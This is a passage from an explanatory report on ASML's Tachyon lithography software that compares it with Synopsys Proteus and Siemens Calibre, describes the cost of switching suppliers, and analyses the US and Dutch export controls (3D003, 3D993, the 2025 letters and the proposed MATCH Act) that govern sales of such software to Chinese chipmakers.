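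The speedups overstate the financial gain because they compare different hardware. NVIDIA and imec estimate that the computing cost of each layer falls by a factor of 5.7. In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that TSMC was using cuLitho and had improved its cost effectiveness or cycle time by 20–50% over CPU-based work, at the same cost of ownership. TSMC's result is probably a better guide for other chipmakers than the estimate, since it comes from a company that prints advanced chips in volume.

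There is less public evidence of how much GPUs help Tachyon. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says that the company improved the performance of its OPC for curved masks and that machine learning makes its models faster and more accurate. It does not give a speedup from GPUs.

### Tachyon, Proteus and Calibre compared

| | Tachyon (ASML) | Proteus (Synopsys) | Calibre (Siemens) |
|---|---|---|---|
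| OPC and verification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse lithography | Yes; its results also train the neural network | Yes; tested on a full memory-chip layer | Yes |
| GPU support | Planned for all products in 2023 | Works with cuLitho | Siemens was not among the cuLitho partners named in 2023 |
| Closest links | ASML scanners and wafer measurement | Synopsys chip-design software | Siemens chip-design software |
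| Examples of users or partners | STMicroelectronics, SK Hynix | SK Hynix, imec | Samsung |

The three products do largely the same jobs and differ mainly in what they connect to. Tachyon has the closest links to the scanner, while Siemens and Synopsys also sell chip design software. Designers commonly use Calibre to check that a layout follows a factory's rules, so Siemens can warn them about printing problems before the design reaches the factory.

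Mentor and Samsung trained a neural network to find likely hot spots in a layout. On two test chips, it reduced the area that needed full simulation to 1–5% and found 90% of the potential problems, according to Tech Design Forum's *Litho hotspot analysis gets machine-learning turbocharge*. The network is useful during design, but it misses too many problems to replace verification of the finished mask.

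Large chipmakers use more than one supplier. SK Hynix, whose researcher had praised Tachyon's assist features in 2011, later worked with Synopsys on ILT for a full layer of contact holes in a memory chip. In results presented in 2017, Meng and colleagues reported that the layer needed one mask instead of the two required for double patterning, and tolerated about 20% more focus drift. Samsung worked with Mentor and also signed the contract with XTAL. Chipmakers can also develop some of the software themselves, as Intel did in its early ILT work.

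The imec test is the most direct evidence that a competitor's software can work with ASML's most advanced types of scanner. Proteus corrected masks for an ASML EUV scanner with a freeform source, and the average error in simulation was below 0.2 nm. The masks also printed well on wafers. However, imec works closely with ASML, so another customer might find it harder to get the necessary scanner data.

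### Why market shares are uncertain

In its headline results for 2025, ASML reported net sales of €32.7 billion, including €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading machines already in use, but gave no separate figure for computational lithography. Market shares for Tachyon are therefore outside estimates, and none is reliable enough to use here. A share based on sales would also leave out software that chipmakers write for themselves.

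### What it costs to switch

A chipmaker that replaces Tachyon has to buy a new licence and fit the new software's models to its own process. ILT needs especially accurate models because it uses the predicted effect of a change at every point on the mask, while OPC needs predictions only at selected points along the edges. Meng and colleagues recommend separate models for assist features and for the shapes that print, which adds to the work. A neural network trained on Tachyon's results would probably need retraining too.

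Engineers then have to rewrite the correction recipes, the detailed instructions for each layer. The recipe in the imec test pulled facing line ends back by 1 nm to stop them from merging. It treated lines near the wide power lines differently, because small changes to the mask there had large effects on the wafer. It also prevented the software from moving the sides of lines shorter than 50 nm to correct their ends. Engineers develop many such exceptions through trial and error, and these may not work the same way in another program.

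Finally, the chipmaker has to make new masks and prove that they print as well as the old ones. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took 7,350 microscope images and almost 1.5 million measurements to check their 25 layouts. A factory would also have to show that its yield had not fallen, and a mistake could ruin wafers worth far more than the software. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to keep a working Tachyon recipe even if a competitor's product is just as good.

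Switching is much easier at the start of a new process generation, when engineers have to build new models and recipes anyway. A chipmaker can also switch one layer at a time and keep Tachyon for the others. An advanced chipmaker that is free to buy from all three suppliers could therefore probably do without Tachyon, although a sudden switch during production would be slow and expensive.

The main exception may be High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type of scanner, which has a numerical aperture of 0.55. ASML expects these scanners to start supporting high-volume production in 2027. In 2025, it improved its software that optimizes the source, the mask and the scanner's optical wavefront together for these machines. Few customers have used High-NA scanners enough to supply Siemens or Synopsys with their own measurements.

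## Export controls on lithography software for China (2020–2026)

Tachyon is under export control, but whether a sale to China needs a licence depends on the kind of mask and the buyer. Selling software for EUV masks to any Chinese buyer requires a licence, while software for DUV masks, the kind Chinese factories can use, needs one mainly when the buyer makes advanced chips. The most important rules are American, and they apply to Tachyon because its developers work in California and US export law covers American software wherever it goes.

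### What the control list covers

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls and keeps a list of sensitive items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

ECCN 3D003 covers computational lithography software "specially designed" for developing patterns on EUV masks, according to *Classification Details*, an online copy of the entry. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed on this control in December 2019, and the United States adopted it in October 2020. The European Union has the same entry on its list, so ASML would need a Dutch licence to send such software to China from the Netherlands.

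This control has little effect on Chinese chipmakers at present. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV scanners out of China since 2019, so Chinese factories have little use for EUV masks. The control would matter more if a Chinese company built a working EUV scanner.

The United States unilaterally added ECCN 3D993 in December 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Paragraph c of the entry covers computational lithography software "designed or modified" for developing or producing patterns on DUV masks. Exporters had to comply from 31 December 2024.

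Both entries define computational lithography broadly enough to include OPC, source-mask optimization, inverse lithography and verification, so they cover Proteus and Calibre as well as Tachyon. Other paragraphs of 3D993 cover chip-design software for multipatterning and software that increases the number of wafers a controlled DUV scanner processes per hour by more than 1%.

### Why the United States added DUV software

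The bureau gave two technical reasons for the new control. Computational lithography can enable DUV to print features smaller than 40 nm, and it helps with the "complex mask decomposition necessary for multipatterning". Decomposition means dividing the shapes of one dense layer among several masks.

The 40 nm figure is consistent with the resolution formula, which shows that the best DUV scanners need a k1 of 0.28 to print a half-pitch of 40 nm. The software therefore helps a factory get within a few nanometres of the 36 nm limit for a single exposure.

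The US rules for scanners use the same formula. They control certain DUV scanners that can print 45 nm or less, and they set the formula's K at 0.25 for every machine. The best DUV scanners therefore count as 36 nm machines. With a K of 0.35, which suits an easier process, they would count as 50 nm machines and fall outside the threshold. Because K is fixed, these scanners meet the threshold even if their owners lack the software needed to get the most out of the optics, which is the software that 3D993 restricts.

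### Who needs a licence

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's ECCN, its destination, the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. Four possible sales of Tachyon show how the rules apply together.

Under 3D003, ASML needs a licence to sell EUV software to any buyer in China, even a university or a factory that makes only older chips.

DUV software for a Footnote 5 entity also needs a licence. The US Entity List names organisations to which American companies cannot freely export, and Footnote 5 marks those that the US government ties to advanced chip production, including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Section 742.6(a)(11) of the export regulations, as in force in June 2026 (eCFR, *Regional stability*), requires a licence for 3D993 items going to these entities but does not cover the rest of China. By contrast, 3D992 items, which include software for designing advanced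 chip packages, need a licence for export to anywhere in China.

The bureau's treatment of related equipment suggests that it chose the narrower rule because DUV mask software helps make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in making older ones. The bureau created a category, 3B993, for machines with the same two uses, and judged that they did not justify a nationwide licence requirement.

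The new entry had a limited effect on SMIC, which had been on the Entity List since December 2020 and already needed a licence for American software of any kind. However, the bureau excluded 3D993 software from a new exception that lets one listed factory buy less sensitive items for older chips without a licence.

If the buyer makes advanced chips but is not on the list, section 742.6(a)(11) does not apply. ASML would still need a licence under section 744.23, which applies when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that an item will help produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced ones. For logic chips, "advanced" broadly means the 16/14 nm generation and below. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the 2024 rule set the threshold at a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square microns or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

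Slides from the ESD Alliance's *2026 Export Webinar* (2026), an event of the chip-design software industry, explain that section 744.23 also requires a licence for software in Category 3 of the control list when the seller does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. ECCN 3D993 belongs to Category 3, so this rule can apply to it even when the factory is not on the Entity List. The bureau also warned sellers that if one building makes advanced chips, they must treat a connected building as advanced too, unless they can show otherwise. ASML would seldom be in doubt about what a factory makes, because its engineers have to fit Tachyon's models to the customer's process.

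In the last case, the buyer is an unlisted factory that ASML knows makes only mature chips. ASML can normally sell it DUV software without a US licence, unless the factory has military ties that trigger other rules. Much of China's chip industry falls into this group.

This leaves a risk of diversion, because a company could buy Tachyon for a mature factory and use it in an advanced one. Moving the software to a Footnote 5 entity inside China needs a licence, just as an export does, but officials would find a copied program much harder to notice than a scanner the size of a bus.

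### Licence keys, updates and cloud access

Commercial software often needs a key, a code from the supplier that lets it run, so a factory that already had the program might need only a new key. The regulations did not spell out how they treated keys until December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that a key has the same classification as the software it unlocks. This includes keys that renew an existing subscription, even for a customer who had lawful access before.

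Suppose ASML gave a factory a three-year key in January 2023, and the United States designated the factory a Footnote 5 entity in December 2024. The software would keep running until January 2026, but ASML would then need an export licence to renew the key. A permanent key would not expire. A licence for the original sale covers keys but not upgrades, so the supplier has to check whether a new version needs its own approval.

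The rules are less clear for cloud computing. According to the ESD Alliance slides, letting a customer use software on a remote server is not inherently an export, although downloading the program or creating controlled technology with it may be. In principle, a Chinese factory could send its layouts to a foreign server and get corrected masks back. The factory would have to trust a foreign company with its customers' designs. An American supplier would also face separate US rules that, since October 2022, have restricted what American citizens, residents and companies may do to support advanced chip production in China, even when the product itself is outside US export law.

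### Software written outside the United States

ASML could not escape the US rules just by moving Tachyon's engineers to Europe. For exports to China, US law generally covers a foreign product if more than 25% of its value comes from controlled American content. Tachyon includes more than two decades of work done in Santa Clara, so ASML would probably have to replace a large part of the code to get below that threshold.

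Foreign direct product rules extend US law to some foreign-made items produced with American technology, software or machines, so they might cover even a program with no American code. The December 2024 rule created two of them for chipmaking, one for Footnote 5 entities and one for especially advanced equipment. Both apply only to commodities, meaning physical goods, so they could cover a Dutch scanner or a Japanese etching machine but not a correction program written entirely in Europe.

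Huawei is a partial exception because an older foreign direct product rule for the company and its listed affiliates covers foreign-made items in general, which can include software. In 2024 the bureau added 3D993 software and the related technology to the American inputs that can trigger the rule. A European program built with these inputs could therefore need a US licence if Huawei were the buyer.

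### Dutch rules and ASML's response

The Netherlands has its own controls on DUV scanners. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its most advanced DUV immersion models, and in September 2024 the government extended the requirement to two older models. In April 2025 it added more measuring and inspection equipment. These measures mainly cover machines and their software. The American rules are probably stricter for a program that corrects DUV masks.

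The December 2024 foreign direct product rules largely exempt goods from the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. The bureau explained that these governments belong to multilateral export control groups and can control key equipment themselves. Despite the exemption, American-made software such as Tachyon remains under US law, even if ASML ships it from its Dutch headquarters in Veldhoven.

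When the United States published the rule, ASML noted that the changes added software and measurement technology to the restrictions and named more Chinese factories. The company still expected its 2025 sales to fall within its earlier forecast of €30–35 billion, and actual sales were within that range. Tachyon's sales are too small to show in the total, so it reveals little about them.

### The letters of 2025

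In late May 2025, the Commerce Department sent letters to Synopsys, Siemens and Cadence, the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, requiring licences for sales to China. Cadence disclosed that its letter covered ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991, which are older and broader categories than 3D993. Synopsys stopped sales and services in China. The department withdrew the restrictions in early July as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and the companies restored access.

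ASML was not among the companies that reported receiving a letter. For about five weeks, a Chinese factory may have found it easier to buy Tachyon than Proteus, because Synopsys had halted its Chinese business generally. Calibre originated at Mentor Graphics, an American company, so it is exposed to US law in much the same way as Tachyon. A Chinese factory that switches among the three suppliers therefore still depends on US government decisions. The department can also impose a requirement on one supplier at a time by letter, without publishing a new rule.

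### What the MATCH Act would change

Congress is considering a much broader restriction, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, which Senators Ricketts, Kim, Risch and Schumer introduced in April 2026. The bill would affect software as well as hardware.

The bill would create controls on chipmaking equipment covering all of China. It would also require the United States and its allies to refuse exports of any "applicable item" to "covered facilities". An applicable item is any item that is or can be made subject to US export regulations. Those regulations count software and technology as items, so the term includes Tachyon without naming it. The bill would also stop servicing at these factories, which could end technical support for copies of the software already there.

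According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the covered facilities include every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Controls on these companies would no longer distinguish between mature and advanced factories, so an SMIC factory making simple power chips would face the same refusal as one making AI processors.

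The bill would also cover more foreign software, because its definition includes foreign products that contain any American content or are made directly with American software or technology. A European version of Tachyon would almost certainly meet one of these tests. If an ally did not adopt matching controls within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose them itself, although it could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days.

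The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is somewhat milder. It would give allies 240 days and expire after five years. It would also set a presumption of denial, which leaves officials some room to approve a sale. Its definition of an applicable item is nearly the same, so it too would cover software.

The MATCH Act was not law in early December 2026. On 5 December, the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was trying to include it in the annual defence bill and expected a final vote before the holiday recess. Negotiators could still change the wording that affects software.

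European governments object to the bill because it would override their export decisions. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The public argument is mostly about scanners. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. Tachyon would account for only a small part of either figure.

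### How far the controls bind

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips made without EUV in 2022, two years before the United States created 3D993. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, explains that a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that without EUV, SMIC has to split each of the dozen or so most critical layers over two to four DUV exposures. Twelve such layers would need 24 to 48 masks, and software has to divide the pattern among them and correct each one. SMIC therefore had working software for this, whatever it was, before the new control began.

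That limits the control's effect on existing production. A factory with an installed program, a valid key, fitted models and finished recipes can keep making the same chips. It can also copy a finished mask design without running the correction again. Losing the supplier matters more when the factory changes its process, because engineers then have to refit the models without the supplier's help and may need features that their old version lacks.

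SMIC's work on 5 nm chips is therefore a better test of the controls than its 7 nm production. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than that of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and that as few as 20% of the chips are usable. Poor mask correction and the extra exposures SMIC needs because it has no EUV scanners could both contribute to such a low yield, and the estimates do not separate their effects.

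In their American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres call the December 2024 measures "meaningful speed bumps" that will not stop Huawei, SMIC's main customer for advanced chips, because China has a large stock of DUV scanners and a "robust domestic software industry". They want tighter controls on scanners, so they have some reason to stress the weakness of the present rules. Their case is strong on scanners. They estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 DUV immersion scanners from ASML in 2024 alone. They offer much less evidence on software, and do not show that a Chinese program corrects masks for SMIC's 7 nm chips.

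Dongfang Jingyuan, XTAL's sister company, is the best-documented Chinese supplier. ASML's warning in its 2021 annual report does not show which generations of chips Dongfang's products could handle. The 2020 paper on choosing layout clips also does not show how well a Chinese simulator performs, because the team tested its method with Tachyon.

US rules also make it harder for Chinese suppliers to learn from Tachyon in this way. Section 744.23 requires a licence for listed American items that will help a Chinese company develop chipmaking equipment or related software. ASML would probably need a licence to give Dongfang a copy of Tachyon for comparison. Chinese developers can still compare their predictions with printed wafers if a factory shares its measurements. SMIC and other advanced chipmakers now have a strong reason to share them, because they can no longer count on a foreign supplier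 to renew a software key.
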